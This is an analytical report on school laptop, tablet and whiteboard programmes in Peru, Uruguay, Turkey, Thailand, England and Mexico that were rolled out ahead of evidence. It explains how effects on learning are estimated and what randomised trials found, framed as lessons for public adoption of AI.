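# Government Technology Rollouts to Schools That Ran Ahead of the Evidence, and What They Suggest about Public Use of AI

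## The school technology programmes and how their effects can be measured

From the early 2000s, governments bought laptops, tablets and interactive whiteboards (touch-sensitive boards linked to a computer and projector) for millions of schoolchildren. Ministers expected the devices to raise attainment, teach digital skills, or give poor children what richer ones already had at home. Many of these purchases were rollouts, meaning the supply of a technology to a whole school system or public service. Ministers usually ordered these rollouts before anyone had reliably measured how the devices affected learning. Several governments are now supplying frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, to schools and public offices. The earlier programmes are an obvious source of guidance because researchers have had more than a decade to study them.

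### Laptops

Nicholas Negroponte, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, presented the best-known laptop scheme, One Laptop per Child (OLPC), at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2005. The non-profit project aimed to build a $100 computer with which children in poor countries would teach themselves and each other. *One Laptop Per Child* (Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma, 2009) reports that he forecast shipments of up to 150 million machines a year by the end of 2007. By June 2009 OLPC had distributed a few hundred thousand, and its website listed the laptop at $199, excluding the cost of deployment, teacher training and repairs. *Can One Laptop per Child Save the World's Poor?* (Warschauer and Ames, 2010) cites an estimate of about $75 per pupil per year for a complete programme. Rwanda, one of the countries that joined, was then spending about $109 per pupil per year on all of primary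 education.

Latin American governments took 82% of the One Laptop per Child laptops. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that Peru received about 902,000 and Uruguay about 585,000, and that governments eventually paid about $200 per laptop. Both countries ran one-to-one programmes, in which every pupil gets a personal device. Peru launched its programme in 2008 with 40,000 laptops for about 500 schools in the poorest regions, and sent solar panels to schools without electricity. The laptops held 39 applications and about 200 e-books, but the schools had almost no internet access.

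Uruguay went further and supplied every state primary school. President Tabaré Vázquez's government announced the programme, Plan Ceibal, in December 2006 and wanted to complete it before his term ended. *Building and sustaining national ICT/education agencies* (Severin, 2016) reports that the laptops were first used in one school of 150 pupils in May 2007, that 100,000 more were ordered that October, and that 341,259 children had been supplied by the end of 2009. Public spending was about $100 per child per year, including training, connections and support. *Laptop for every pupil in Uruguay* (Psetizki, 2009) put the cost to the state at $260 per child, including maintenance. The programme continued after that government left office, and Giga, an international initiative on school internet access, counts about 1.68 million devices distributed since 2007.

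### Tablets

Turkey planned the largest of these programmes. Its FATİH project, a Turkish acronym for "movement to increase opportunities and technology", was to give every pupil from grade 5 to grade 12 a tablet and put a whiteboard in every classroom. Pouezevara, Dincer and colleagues (2013), in *Turkey's FATIH project*, thought its goals and approach were poorly understood for a project of its size. The pilot began in 2010 with 8,500 tablets in 52 schools, according to Daily Sabah's *More tablets for students as Turkey looks to improve education* (2015). In 2013 the government was preparing a tender for some 11 million tablets, and Invest in Türkiye's *Countdown begins for Türkiye’s high-tech Fatih Project* (2013) put the cost of the whole project at around $7 billion.

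Delivery fell far behind schedule. By May 2017 the ministry had handed out about 1.4 million tablets, against a target of 10 million by 2020 (Cantürk, 2017, *Turkey to distribute 2.5 million tablets for education initiative*). According to a parliamentary question on record at the TBMM, Turkey's national assembly, the project was originally due to finish in 2014 and is now due in 2027, and spending in 2024 was 9.93 billion lira.

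Thailand's Puea Thai party promised free handheld computers to a million pupils before winning the 2011 election. Its government then bought a first 400,000 tablets for $32.8 million, or $82 each, according to AFP's *Thailand buys Chinese tablet computers for schools* (2012). Distribution to 860,000 first-grade pupils began in mid-2012 on a budget of 1.7 billion baht, according to Bangkok Post's *One student, one tablet to be revived*. South China Morning Post's *Thailand orders 1.2 million tablet computers for pupils* describes the next order, at $63 to $93 per tablet, as part of a plan to equip 13 million pupils.

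### Interactive whiteboards

A whiteboard serves a whole class, so whiteboards are supplied per classroom and the teacher is the main user. England's government provided £10 million in 2003–04 for whiteboards in primary schools in 21 local authorities. Schools added money from their own budgets, and *Evaluation of the Primary Schools Whiteboard Expansion Project* (Somekh, Haldane and colleagues, 2007) found that schools installed about twice as many boards as the grant had paid for.

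Mexico's Enciclomedia combined a whiteboard, a projector and a computer with digital versions of the national textbooks for grades 5 and 6. The government began designing it in 2001, formally launched it in August 2003 and had equipped 145,377 classrooms by 2006. That was 65.2% of the classrooms in those grades, according to *Equipamiento de Escuelas de Educación Básica*, a report by the federal audit office, the Auditoría Superior de la Federación. Mail & Guardian's *A click for Zapata* (2007) reported that the programme reached more than 95% of the children, so the sources disagree even on its coverage. Equipping one classroom cost about $5,000, according to the press report *Mexican classrooms go hi-tech*. Congress allocated 9,412 million pesos over 2005–07, according to *Resultados y Recomendaciones al Programa Enciclomedia*, the report of an inquiry by the lower house, the Cámara de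 Diputados.

| Programme | Dates | Scale | Price | Stated aims | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, OLPC laptops | OLPC announced 2005; national launch 2008 | About 902,000 laptops | About $200 per laptop | A laptop for every pupil in schools in the poorest regions; children teaching themselves | Cueto and colleagues; Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma |
| Uruguay, Plan Ceibal laptops | Announced December 2006; all state primary schools by end of 2009 | About 585,000 OLPC laptops | About $200 per laptop; about $100 per child per year in all | Equal access, social inclusion, educational opportunity | Cueto and colleagues; Severin |
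| Turkey, FATİH tablets and whiteboards | Pilot 2010; mass tender 2013 | About 1.4 million tablets by May 2017; target of 432,288 whiteboards | About $7 billion (2013 estimate) | Equal opportunity, effective learning, a domestic tablet industry | Cantürk; Invest in Türkiye |
| Thailand, One Tablet Per Child | Election pledge 2011; supply from mid-2012 | About 850,000 tablets, then an order for 1.2 million | $82 per tablet at first, then $63–93 | Higher standards; a smaller gap between rich and poor pupils | AFP; South China Morning Post |
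| England, primary whiteboards | 2003–04 | Primary schools in 21 local authorities | £10 million central grant | Wider use of whiteboards; the official evaluation covered literacy, mathematics and teaching methods | Somekh and colleagues |
| Mexico, Enciclomedia whiteboards | Formal start August 2003; mass installation to 2006 | 145,377 classrooms | About $5,000 per classroom | Better primary education and an effect on pupils' learning | Auditoría Superior de la Federación; *Mexican classrooms go hi-tech* |

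### Four aims, four kinds of evidence

A programme can fail on one of its aims and meet another, and no single measure covers them all.

Most evaluations examine the aim of raising test scores. Mexico's government committed itself to this aim most plainly, promising an effect on pupils' learning in Enciclomedia's founding document. The Auditoría Superior de la Federación, Mexico's federal audit office, found that the programme had no indicators for measuring that effect.

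Digital skills need a separate test, because pupils can gain them without improving in other subjects. *FATİH Projesi*, a description of the programme on the website of a Turkish state school, Kurtköy Anadolu İmam Hatip Lisesi, lists technology use, analytical thinking and problem-solving among the skills that pupils would gain. In Peru, pupils with laptops became clearly better at operating those laptops but no better at mathematics or reading.

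Uruguay's main aim was equal access, which can largely be measured by counting devices and connections. The Thai government's aim was harder to measure. Its supporters expected tablets to narrow the gap between rich and poor pupils by raising standards, and only test results broken down by family income could confirm that.

Modernisation is the vaguest of the four. The Turkish government wanted tablets made in Turkey, partnerships with foreign technology firms and eventually exports. A mathematics exam could not measure whether it achieved any of these.

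Defenders of these programmes can therefore object that judging them by flat test scores overlooks their main purpose. The objection has some force for Uruguay, where inclusion was the first priority from the start. But Severin, whose account of Plan Ceibal is sympathetic, says its main intended long-run effect was on education and learning. Severin also warned that the programme might lose political support if test results repeatedly failed to improve. So learning is a fair test of all these programmes, as long as it is not the only one.

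### Estimating an effect

Suppose a school gives each of its ten-year-olds a tablet in September. The class averaged 52 points out of 100 on a mathematics test beforehand, and a year later it averages 58. The effect of the tablets is the difference between 58 and the counterfactual, the average the same children would have reached that year without tablets. The six-point gain doesn't measure this effect, because the children are also a year older and have had a year of lessons. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so an impact evaluation, a study of what a programme changed, has to estimate it from other children.

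In a neighbouring school without tablets, the average rose from 50 to 54. If the first school would also have gained four points without tablets, then the tablets added two of its six points. That assumption may be wrong, because schools that volunteer for new technology may have more energetic heads, and ministries may send devices to the poorest schools first. In either case, comparing the two schools would be misleading.

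A natural experiment makes the comparison more believable by using differences in timing, place or eligibility that are unrelated to the schools' prospects, such as a delivery schedule or a birthday cut-off. Uruguay's laptops reached the Florida region in 2007, most of the country in 2008 and the capital, Montevideo, in 2009, so children of the same age received them at different times. Researchers using those dates must still argue that scores in early and late regions would have changed in parallel without the laptops, and a capital city is not an obvious match for a rural region.

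A randomised trial uses a lottery to decide which schools receive a technology. If a ministry draws 50 of 100 schools to receive tablets, the two groups differ at the start only by chance. Peru's government held such a lottery among poor rural schools, and Cueto and colleagues followed 531 of them, 296 chosen for laptops and 235 not. A lottery can also separate the effect of a device from the effects of other changes introduced with it. In *Active Learning Experiment*, Berlinski and Busso randomly assigned 85 schools in Costa Rica to five conditions for a three-month geometry unit. One group kept the old curriculum and another received a new one without technology. The other three had the new curriculum with a whiteboard, a computer lab or one computer per pupil. Comparing results under the new curriculum with and without a whiteboard estimates the whiteboard's effect.

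Point gains on different tests are hard to compare directly, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. If the SD in the example is 20 points, a two-point gain is 0.10 SD, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

Chance can still put slightly stronger schools in one group. The size of this error depends mostly on the number of schools, because pupils in one school share teachers and a neighbourhood, and testing more of them adds little new information. With J schools split evenly between the groups, n pupils tested in each and a share ρ of the variation in scores lying between schools, the standard error (the typical chance error) in SD units is

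SE = 2 × √[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) / J]

If ρ is 0.15 and n is 25, both plausible values, the standard error with 100 schools is about 0.086 SD. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. In the example, the interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.27 SD, or from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 5.4.

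That interval includes zero, so the finding is a null result. It does not show that tablets had no effect, because the data are compatible with anything from slight harm to a worthwhile gain. With 1,000 schools and the same two-point difference, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.05 to 0.15 SD and exclude zero.

Null results differ greatly in value for this reason. Cueto and colleagues pooled eight years of second-grade examinations and could rule out gains above 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading, which is precise enough for a ministry to act on. Under the assumptions above, a null result from ten schools would have a margin of error of about 0.5 SD either way.

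### When supply outpaces the evidence

In this report, a rollout ran ahead of the evidence if the government committed to supplying the technology nationally before any study existed that could have detected a realistic effect on learning. The commitment could be a presidential announcement, a campaign pledge or a signed contract. A rollout can meet this definition even if the technology worked or officials had some information about it.

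The number of schools a trial needs depends on how large an effect is realistic. Cueto and colleagues report that another team, which studied internet connections in Peruvian schools, found gains of 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. By that standard, 0.10 SD is an optimistic expectation for a device. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, so with the values above a ministry would need about 580 schools to detect 0.10 SD. It would need fewer if it also had pupils' earlier scores and used them to explain part of the variation.

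The first government trials of these technologies were much smaller than that. Uruguay announced national supply five months before its one-school pilot. Thailand's ruling party made its pledge before the government tried 600 machines in five schools, according to Asia Media's *Do Tablet PCs Really Make the (First) Grade?* (2012). Mexico's president ordered Enciclomedia into more than 165,000 classrooms, and the next government's head of educational planning told the Mail & Guardian that there should have been a pilot first. Turkey's pilot was the largest, with 52 schools. Even with 52 more schools, drawn by lottery, as a comparison group, it could have reliably detected only gains of about 0.24 standard deviations or more.

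England is the mildest case. The grant covered only part of the country, and an official evaluation followed, but it came out in July 2007, long after schools had reached twice the number of boards the government had set out to buy.

Some advocates rejected testing laptops first. Warschauer and Ames quote Negroponte asking his audience to imagine a proposal for pilots and control groups to establish whether electricity improves people's lives. He argued that nobody would wait for the results, and that nobody should wait with laptops either. The comparison holds only if a laptop's benefit is as obvious as a lamp's, which a household can see on the first evening. But a gain of 0.10 SD is two points on the test in the example. A teacher with 25 pupils could not see a gain that small, because scores vary by far more than that from one year's class to the next.

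## Theory and pilot studies available when governments decided

Negroponte's confidence that laptops needed no trial rested on a theory of learning developed by Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who had earlier worked in Geneva with the psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget held that children build their understanding by acting on the world and do not simply take it over from adults. Papert's version, constructionism, adds that children learn best while making something that other people can look at, "whether it's a sand castle on the beach or a theory of the universe". In the late 1960s he helped create Logo, a programming language in which a child types commands to steer a "turtle", a small robot or a marker on the screen. To make the turtle draw a circle, she has to work out that a circle is a short step and a slight turn, repeated many times, so she encounters that piece of geometry because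 she needs it. Papert wanted children to program computers, and in *Mindstorms* (1980) he complained that in many schools "the computer is being used to program the child".

Negroponte turned this theory into a plan for supplying machines, which he liked to call "an education project, not a laptop project." One Laptop per Child asked governments to let children own the laptops and take them home, to start with young children, and to equip every child in a school at once. The laptops were to be connected to each other and loaded with free software that pupils could take apart. Each condition follows from Papert's account. A child cannot tinker for long on a shared machine in a computer room, and children can teach one another only if their friends have laptops too. The plan gave teachers very little to do. Negroponte went further than Papert here and maintained that children with a connected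 laptop would learn even if nobody stayed to teach them.

If he was right, pupils would spend much of their laptop time making things, and would learn more even where teachers had no training. Remote schools with weak teaching would have the most to gain. The advocates were much vaguer about which skills would improve, and by how much, as Pouezevara and colleagues complained in their 2013 brief on Turkey's programme. They added that the evidence for children teaching themselves was still largely anecdotal. They also described some advocates' fallback argument that governments should distribute laptops first and settle the teaching model later, once children had shown what they needed. They replied that programmes consisting mainly or only of devices had failed many times.

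Researchers had tested part of the theory long before 2005. In 1984 Roy Pea and Midian Kurland of Bank Street College in New York reported that children who had spent a year learning Logo planned tasks no better than children of the same age who had not. Papert replied that asking what "the computer" does to children is like asking whether wood produces good houses. That is a reasonable defence of Logo, since a single weak course proves little about the idea. It is much less useful to a minister about to buy a million laptops, because it also implies that supplying computers does not by itself improve learning.

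### The first laptop pilots

Peru first tried the laptops in 2007 in Arahuay, an Andean village where about 50 primary pupils received them. Journalists and officials described enthusiastic children, but had no similar village without laptops for comparison. By the end of that year the government had ordered more than 270,000 machines. In Haiti, researchers watched lessons for several weeks during one of the earliest pilots. Pouezevara and colleagues relate that the researchers found the laptops easily distracted pupils, but less so as the teacher took a more active part. That result counts against the idea that teachers could stand aside, though classroom observation cannot measure how much pupils learned.

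Thailand came closer to a proper test. It received about 500 of the laptops for at least five sites, according to OLPC News' *OLPC Thailand Update*, and the first 20 prototypes went to a village school at the end of 2006. The largest site, a state school of about 1,000 pupils in Chiang Mai province, gave 300 laptops to classes in grades 1 to 5 from 2008 and compared those classes' results with those of its other classes. Parents had to agree to their children joining the laptop classes, which had more applicants than places. Families who applied probably differed from those who didn't, which may have made the laptops look more effective than they were.

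Researchers at Chiang Mai University who studied the Thai pilots found that pupils with laptops got neither better nor worse marks. Anand Sripitakkiat, the lecturer who presented the study, said pupils needed a new kind of classroom more than a small free laptop. The government had already dropped its plan for a million laptops after Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra lost power. His sister, Yingluck Shinawatra, became prime minister after the 2011 election.

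### Thailand's five schools

Advice on how to test the promised tablets was available within weeks of that election. Kenan Institute Asia (2011) proposed starting in small, poor and rural schools, evaluating the results, then supplying other schools in phases from about 2013. It reasoned that anything that worked there would probably work better in larger, richer schools. In September, Suranand Vejjajiva, a former minister in Thaksin's cabinet, predicted in *Thailand's one tablet per child policy* (Vejjajiva, 2011) that merely buying tablets and handing them to pupils would guarantee failure. He also wanted the whole plan explained to the public first.

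Thailand's Education Ministry ran a pilot. In November 2011 the minister, Woravat Au-apinyakul, said that 50 first-graders and 50 fourth-graders in each of five schools would receive tablets, with 100 more in reserve. According to the Bangkok Post's *First tablet PCs going out to kids soon* (2011), the study would cover eyesight, reading, writing and learning performance. If the study found that the tablets harmed young children, they could go to older children instead.

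The best-known finding attributed to this pilot, that pupils spent about 75% of their computer time on entertainment, came from a separate survey. Asia Media and CNA (2012) both attribute it to the pilot, but a Bangkok Post report of 9 January 2012, reposted as *Tablet for students* (2012), attributes the figure, 74.9%, to a survey by a campaign group that opposed giving tablets to first-graders. The group questioned 407 parents, teachers, university students and secondary pupils, and none of the three schools it named was in the pilot. At Rachawinit School in Bangkok, which was in the pilot, first-graders only began using tablets in class on 20 January, after the report appeared.

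Srinakharinwirot University in Bangkok ran the study. Its design was better than the misreported figure suggests, because the researchers followed one first-grade and one fourth-grade class in each school, along with pupils who had no tablets. The schools had volunteered, according to Khaosod's *'มศว'นัดพ.ค.เปิดผลศึกษาแจกแท็บเล็ต* (2012). The researchers had only seven or eight weeks to collect data. They concentrated on health and behaviour and did not measure achievement, as the university's president, Chalermchai Boonyaleepun, acknowledged in ASTV Manager Online's *มศว ชี้เด็กเบื่อเนื้อหาในแท็บเล็ต-แนะส่งช่างเทคนิคประกบครู* (2012).

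Within those limits, the researchers learned some useful things, which Prachachat Turakij's *เปิดผลวิจัย "แท็บเลต" พบนักเรียนมีความสร้างสรรค์-ใฝ่รู้ แต่ควรแจกป.4 ก่อนป.1* (2012) reports in the most detail. Pupils became more fluent with the technology and seemed more curious and creative. Their sleep and concentration did not change. Pupils with tablets complained more of sore, irritated and watering eyes, but the researchers did not blame the tablets, because pupils in the comparison group looked at other objects from about the same distance. When a tablet failed during a lesson, teachers could not fix it and went back to the textbook.

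Other impressions were harder to interpret. In *Tablet tryout at Rachawinit School* (Fredrickson, Vanijaka and Intathe, 2012), a teacher credits the tablet with a restless ten-year-old's much better handwriting, but she also explains that he is allowed to use it only after he has practised writing. The extra practice could explain the improvement, and another reward might have produced the same result.

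Chalermchai graded the study B or C and told ASTV Manager Online (*มศว ออกตัวผลวิจัยข้อดี-เสียแท็บเล็ต ใช้เวลา 1-2 ปี*, 2012) that grade A work would need one to two years. The pilot schools were all urban, because the team needed easy travel and internet access, so the results did not represent the whole country. Some teachers preferred their own materials and used the tablets less than the researchers wanted. He said a more thorough study could have produced results in December 2012, but the ministry was going to hand out tablets in June. He defended the work on the ground that administrators always have to decide with incomplete information, which is true, but the ministry still lacked evidence on whether children learned more with tablets.

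The government set its timetable independently of the pilot. On 21 December 2011, as the pilot formally opened, Siam Rath's *มศว"นำร่องแท็บเล็ต ป.1* (2011) reported that Yingluck was already promising tablets for every grade. In January officials were preparing to buy 900,000, a deal that *Thailand's one-child-one-tablet* (2012) put at 2.2 billion baht. The cabinet voted for the purchase on 20 March, according to Bangkok Post's *A bitter tablet to swallow*. Two weeks later, Siam Rath's *ยันแท็บเล็ตสร้างเด็กฉลาด* (2012) reported a new education minister, Suchart Thadathamrongvech, as saying that foreign research showed tablets quickly made pupils cleverer.

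The university was due to deliver its findings on 30 May. Its main policy recommendation was that if money was short, fourth-graders should get tablets before first-graders, because the older children used them better for learning. Chalermchai suggested giving half the tablets to fourth-graders so that researchers could compare the two ages. The government gave them to first-graders, as it had promised.

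### Turkey's 52 schools

Turkey's government announced a tablet for every child in April 2011, two months before a general election. According to Pouezevara and colleagues, it had by then tried the project in four schools, which had received laptops, projectors and whiteboards but no tablets. Daily Sabah later dated the tablet pilot to 2010, but that date fits only this earlier phase. Tablets reached the 52 pilot schools, in 17 provinces, at the start of 2012. Daily Sabah's *Turkey's public school students already receiving free tablets* (2012) put the number of tablets at 8,800 that February and quoted the official in charge as saying the project would bury 300 years of backwardness.

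Researchers from several Turkish universities helped evaluate the pilot. Pamuk, Cakir and colleagues (2013) visited 11 schools in four cities to find out whether teachers and pupils used the equipment, how effective they thought it was and what problems they had. Pamuk (2022), in *Investigation of teachers' reflections on countrywide tablet PC and interactive white board*, used observation, interviews and focus groups with 54 teachers in 11 of the pilot schools. These methods can identify problems with training and equipment, but they cannot show an effect on attainment because they record opinions and include no schools without the devices.

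Pouezevara and colleagues gave the most thorough warning from the period in a December 2013 brief published by RTI International, a US research institute, and the Education Reform Initiative, a Turkish policy group. They criticised the project's targets for counting inputs, such as schools connected and tablets distributed, without saying what pupils should learn. They took no position on whether buying the tablets was a good idea, since the government had already decided. One ministry official told them that the ministry was trying to fit education to the technology it had been given. They also cited research on whiteboards in England, which had mostly found changes in lessons and no measurable gain in attainment.

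The brief disagreed with both critics and supporters of the pilot. Turkish newspapers had reported it as a failure because it produced no gains. The brief replied that four months of use could reveal little beyond problems of distribution and installation, and that nobody had designed the pilot to produce gains. The pilot had been useful for procurement, for example by showing that the tablets needed to communicate with the whiteboards. Pupils used the tablets in lessons only if the teacher did, and without other guidance they mostly took notes on them.

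They recommended controlled studies, an outside evaluator and a commitment to publish the results, good or bad. They pointed out that supplying schools in phases would create comparison groups, because some schools would still be waiting. The ministry's innovation department had planned research on achievement but still lacked an adequate budget for it.

The government kept buying tablets. Daily Sabah reports that the government delivered another 49,000 in 2013, and that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan launched the delivery of 700,000 more on a single day in 2015.

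### What a pilot of this size can detect

Suppose the Thai and Turkish ministries had done everything else right, with a lottery, a comparison group and a test of mathematics. Their pilots would still have been too small. The smallest effect that a trial can reliably find, its minimum detectable effect, is 2.8 times its standard error. Of that, 1.96 is the distance an estimate must lie from zero to exclude it. A true effect of exactly that size would fall short half the time, by chance, and another 0.84 raises the chance of success to 80%. With half the schools receiving the technology, the minimum detectable effect in SD units is

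2.8 × √[(4/J) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)]

J (the total number of schools), n (the number of pupils tested in each) and ρ (the share of score variation between schools) mean the same as in the standard-error formula. With ρ = 0.15 and n = 25 again, the bracket on the right equals 0.184. Ten schools, five with tablets and five without, then give 2.8 × √(0.4 × 0.184), or about 0.76 SD. Five hundred schools give about 0.11 SD.

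| Schools in the trial, half with devices | Smallest effect reliably detected | Same trial, controlling for earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Thailand's five and five more) | 0.76 SD | 0.49 SD |
| 104 (Turkey's 52 and 52 more) | 0.24 SD | 0.15 SD |
| 500 | 0.11 SD | 0.07 SD |

Controlling for earlier scores lowers the threshold because much of the difference between pupils in June already existed in September, and researchers can subtract it. The last column assumes that earlier scores explain 60% of the variation between schools and half of the variation within them. The first term in the bracket then shrinks from 0.15 to 0.06 and the second from 0.034 to 0.017. On those assumptions, a ministry needs about 240 schools to detect an effect of 0.10 SD, compared with about 580 without earlier scores.

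A gain of 0.76 SD would lift an average pupil from the 50th to the 78th percentile. It is about seven times the best result from internet connections in Peruvian schools, even after five years. With so few schools, researchers cannot accurately estimate the chance variation between them, and allowing for that raises the threshold from 0.76 to about 0.87 SD. Testing thousands of pupils in each school would lower the 0.76 threshold only to about 0.69.

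The Thai researchers could have detected somewhat smaller effects if their comparison pupils were in the same schools, because differences between schools would then cancel out. Differences between classes would remain, since each class has its own teacher. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes in the same school, five pairs of classes of 50 can detect an effect of about 0.6 SD in each grade.

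Larger samples would not have removed the bias from comparing volunteers with other schools, or the effect of the unusual care that pilots receive. According to The Nation's *The fun they had*, more than half of the Thai pilot's budget went on preparing teachers and administrators, and Chalermchai urged the ministry to do the same nationally. In the World Bank's *Questions to ask (and not to ask)*, an adviser warned ministries that results from the "hot house environment" of a small, carefully tended pilot would probably not hold at a larger scale. He accepted that politicians might want such pilots to show early success, but told planners to be careful about the lessons they drew.

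Turkey could have run a larger trial with the tablets it delivered in 2013, so the cost of the devices does not explain why nobody ran one. Its pilot used about 170 tablets per school. At that rate, the 49,000 delivered that year could have equipped some 290 schools, more than the 250 that a 500-school trial requires. The ministry would also have had to choose those schools by lottery, leave 250 others waiting, and test pupils in both groups.

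## School laptops: randomised trials and natural experiments

When Peru's government extended its laptop programme to more rural schools in 2009, it chose by lottery which ones would receive laptops. Turkey's government could have done the same with its tablets four years later. Peru had already ordered the laptops, so the trial came too late to inform the purchase. But researchers could compare the winning and losing schools for a decade, in the first study of school laptops to combine a lottery with so long a follow-up.

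### How the lottery worked

The ministry had a list of 1,909 schools to equip next. All were state schools in the poorest rural districts, with electricity and teachers who taught several grades together. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues turned this list into a trial, reported in *Technology and Child Development* (2012). They kept the 741 schools that had complete records and earlier test scores, grouped them by region, size and the share of pupils who were old for their grade, and held a separate draw in each group. This stratification prevents chance from putting most of the large schools in the same arm of the trial. The draws gave laptops to two-thirds of the schools, because the government wanted to keep few schools waiting.

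Practical problems then shrank the sample. The government insisted on equipping every one-teacher school, which removed 79, and the team left out 70 schools that taught in a language other than Spanish. It could afford to survey only eight regions, and it chose large ones where at least 80% of the winning schools had their laptops by August 2009. That left 319 schools, 209 with laptops and 110 without. Dropping whole regions did not bias the comparison, because it removed winners and losers together, but the results describe the regions where delivery went best.

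### Results after 15 months

Most of the laptops arrived around August 2009, and the team tested pupils in October and November 2010. By then the schools selected for laptops had 1.18 computers per pupil, and the comparison schools had 0.12. In the week before the survey, 82% of pupils in the selected schools had used a computer at school, against 26% in the comparison schools.

In each school the researchers tested 15 pupils, five chosen at random from each of three age groups. Testing more would have added little, because about 40% of the variation in scores lay between schools. That share is well above the 15% assumed in the calculations above, which therefore overstated the precision of small pilots in places like rural Peru. The average score in mathematics and language was 0.003 SD higher in laptop schools, with a standard error of 0.055. The 95% confidence interval runs from about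 −0.10 to +0.11 SD, so a gain of 0.10 SD, which would be optimistic for a device, was still just possible.

Each laptop stored a record of its last four sessions, and the researchers copied these records for about three-quarters of the pupils. Almost half had started four or more sessions in the previous week, each lasting about 40 minutes, and 15% had started none. Programming tools made up only 5% of the applications that pupils opened, although Papert's theory implied that children would spend much of this time making things. Music, sound and video applications, some of which Papert might also have counted as making things, made up about 22%, games 18% and the word processor 15%.

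Pupils with laptops did not attend school more often, do more homework or read more than pupils without them. This was even though each laptop held about 200 books, and only a quarter of children in these communities had more than five books at home.

Tests of general mental skills gave a more encouraging result. The researchers used Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a child picks the shape that completes a pattern, along with tests of verbal fluency and of speed in matching symbols to numbers. Pupils in laptop schools scored between 0.09 and 0.13 SD higher on each test. The average gain of 0.11 SD equals about five months of normal progress, but it was not significant at the 5% level. Some examiners had given children too long on two of the tests, though about equally often in both groups of schools. In the journal version of the study, Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017) called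 the evidence for these gains inconclusive.

### Results over ten years

The government had decided to equip the 110 losing schools once that study ended in 2011, so they could no longer serve as a comparison group. Cueto and colleagues therefore used other schools from the same programme. They started with 956 schools, of which 567 had won laptops, and removed 105 one-teacher schools and the 320 selected for the earlier study. That left 531 schools, 296 winners and 235 losers, for their ten-year comparison.

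The researchers relied mainly on records that the state already kept: annual second-grade exams, a school census and a register that has followed each child from school to school since 2012. These records let them test two hopes that the 15-month result had not ruled out. One was that teachers needed time to learn to use the laptops, in which case each new class of second-graders should do better than the last. The other was that benefits would appear later in a child's schooling.

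Second-grade results showed no upward trend between 2009 and 2016. Pooled over those eight years, the estimated effects were −0.04 SD in mathematics and −0.06 SD in reading, with upper limits of 0.05 and 0.03 SD. Those limits are low partly because the estimates are negative. The standard errors, at about 0.05, are hardly smaller than in the 15-month study, and losses of up to about 0.15 SD remain possible. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence against a worthwhile gain than against harm. The examination skips schools with fewer than five second-graders, so only 220 to 380 of the study's 531 schools took part each year, with no difference between winners and losers.

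Older pupils did no better. In eighth grade, the differences were 0.03 SD in mathematics and −0.01 SD in reading, but the researchers could match only about half of the second-graders to a later result.

The lottery mattered because Peruvian schools were improving anyway. Nationally, the share of second-graders who met the mathematics standard rose from 14% in 2009 to 34% in 2016.

In 2013 the team surveyed 140 of the schools to find out why scores had not moved. In losing schools, 28% of teachers reported training in using the laptops, and the figure was 35 percentage points higher in winning schools. Even so, teachers in winning schools did no better on tests of digital skills. Teachers in losing schools used computers in class for 3.7 hours a week, and those in winning schools used them for only 0.8 hours more, a difference that could be due to chance. Pupils in winning schools scored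 0.41 SD higher on a test of operating the programme's own laptop, which runs unusual software. Their advantage on an ordinary PC was 0.17 SD, barely distinguishable from zero, and they had no clear advantage in using the internet.

The economists also found no significant gain in cognitive skills, but this is weaker evidence against an effect than they took it to be. Their estimate was 0.14 SD, slightly larger than the earlier study's 0.11 SD, but it had a wider margin of error because they studied fewer schools. A modest gain remains possible in rural schools, although any such gain has not improved examination results.

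### Why two versions of the study differ on completion

Cueto and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their October 2024 working paper that pupils in laptop schools were less likely to finish primary and secondary school on time. But in the abstract of the 2025 journal article, they reported no significant effects on primary or secondary completion.

The estimates themselves hardly changed between the working paper and the journal version. In the working paper, on-time completion of primary school was 2.2 percentage points lower than the 69.6% in the losing schools. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) summarise the journal version in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* and put the fall at 2.1 points, which they consider too imprecise to rule out no effect.

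The difference is mostly about how to treat a study that tests many outcomes. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in 20. If a team tests seven unrelated outcomes and the programme affects none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The working paper listed seven measures of how far pupils got in school. These overlap, so the risk is lower than 30%, but still well above 5%.

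To correct for this, the economists calculated q-values. A q-value of 0.10 means that if researchers accepted every result at least that strong, they should expect about 10% of the accepted results to be false. The falls in on-time completion of primary school and of secondary school (3.1 points for secondary) both had q-values of 0.134, above the usual limits of 0.05 and 0.10. The working paper already contained these figures and a warning to interpret the falls with caution, but its abstract omitted the warning. *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2025), a short brief for policymakers, also omitted the warning and listed the falls among its main findings.

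The journal's wording is the safer one, though some harm is still plausible. The school census offers partly separate evidence. Each year, the share of pupils moving up a grade was about 1.0 percentage point lower in laptop schools than in losing schools, where it was 86.9%. Children who repeat a grade finish late. The result is significant on its own, but in *One Laptop Per Child* the same researchers report that it only just passes the 10% level after correction. Estimates range from 0.8 to 1.3 points, depending on how they count enrolment. The harm was delay, since about 96% of pupils eventually finished primary school with or without laptops.

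On-time primary completion fell by 3.9 percentage points among children whose parents or guardians had not finished primary school, and by 1.4 points among the rest. Poorer children's use of the laptops for entertainment also rose most. Differences between subgroups are especially likely to be due to chance, so these findings are only suggestive, but they run against the hope that laptops would narrow the gap between rich and poor.

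### Laptops in the comparison schools

From 2011 the government sent some laptops to the losing schools too. Those schools had 0.15 laptops per pupil that year, 0.25 in 2013 and 0.44 in 2019. From 2014 the winning schools' stock shrank as machines broke or went missing. The trial therefore compares schools that had many laptops with schools that had a few, which tends to pull the estimated effect towards zero.

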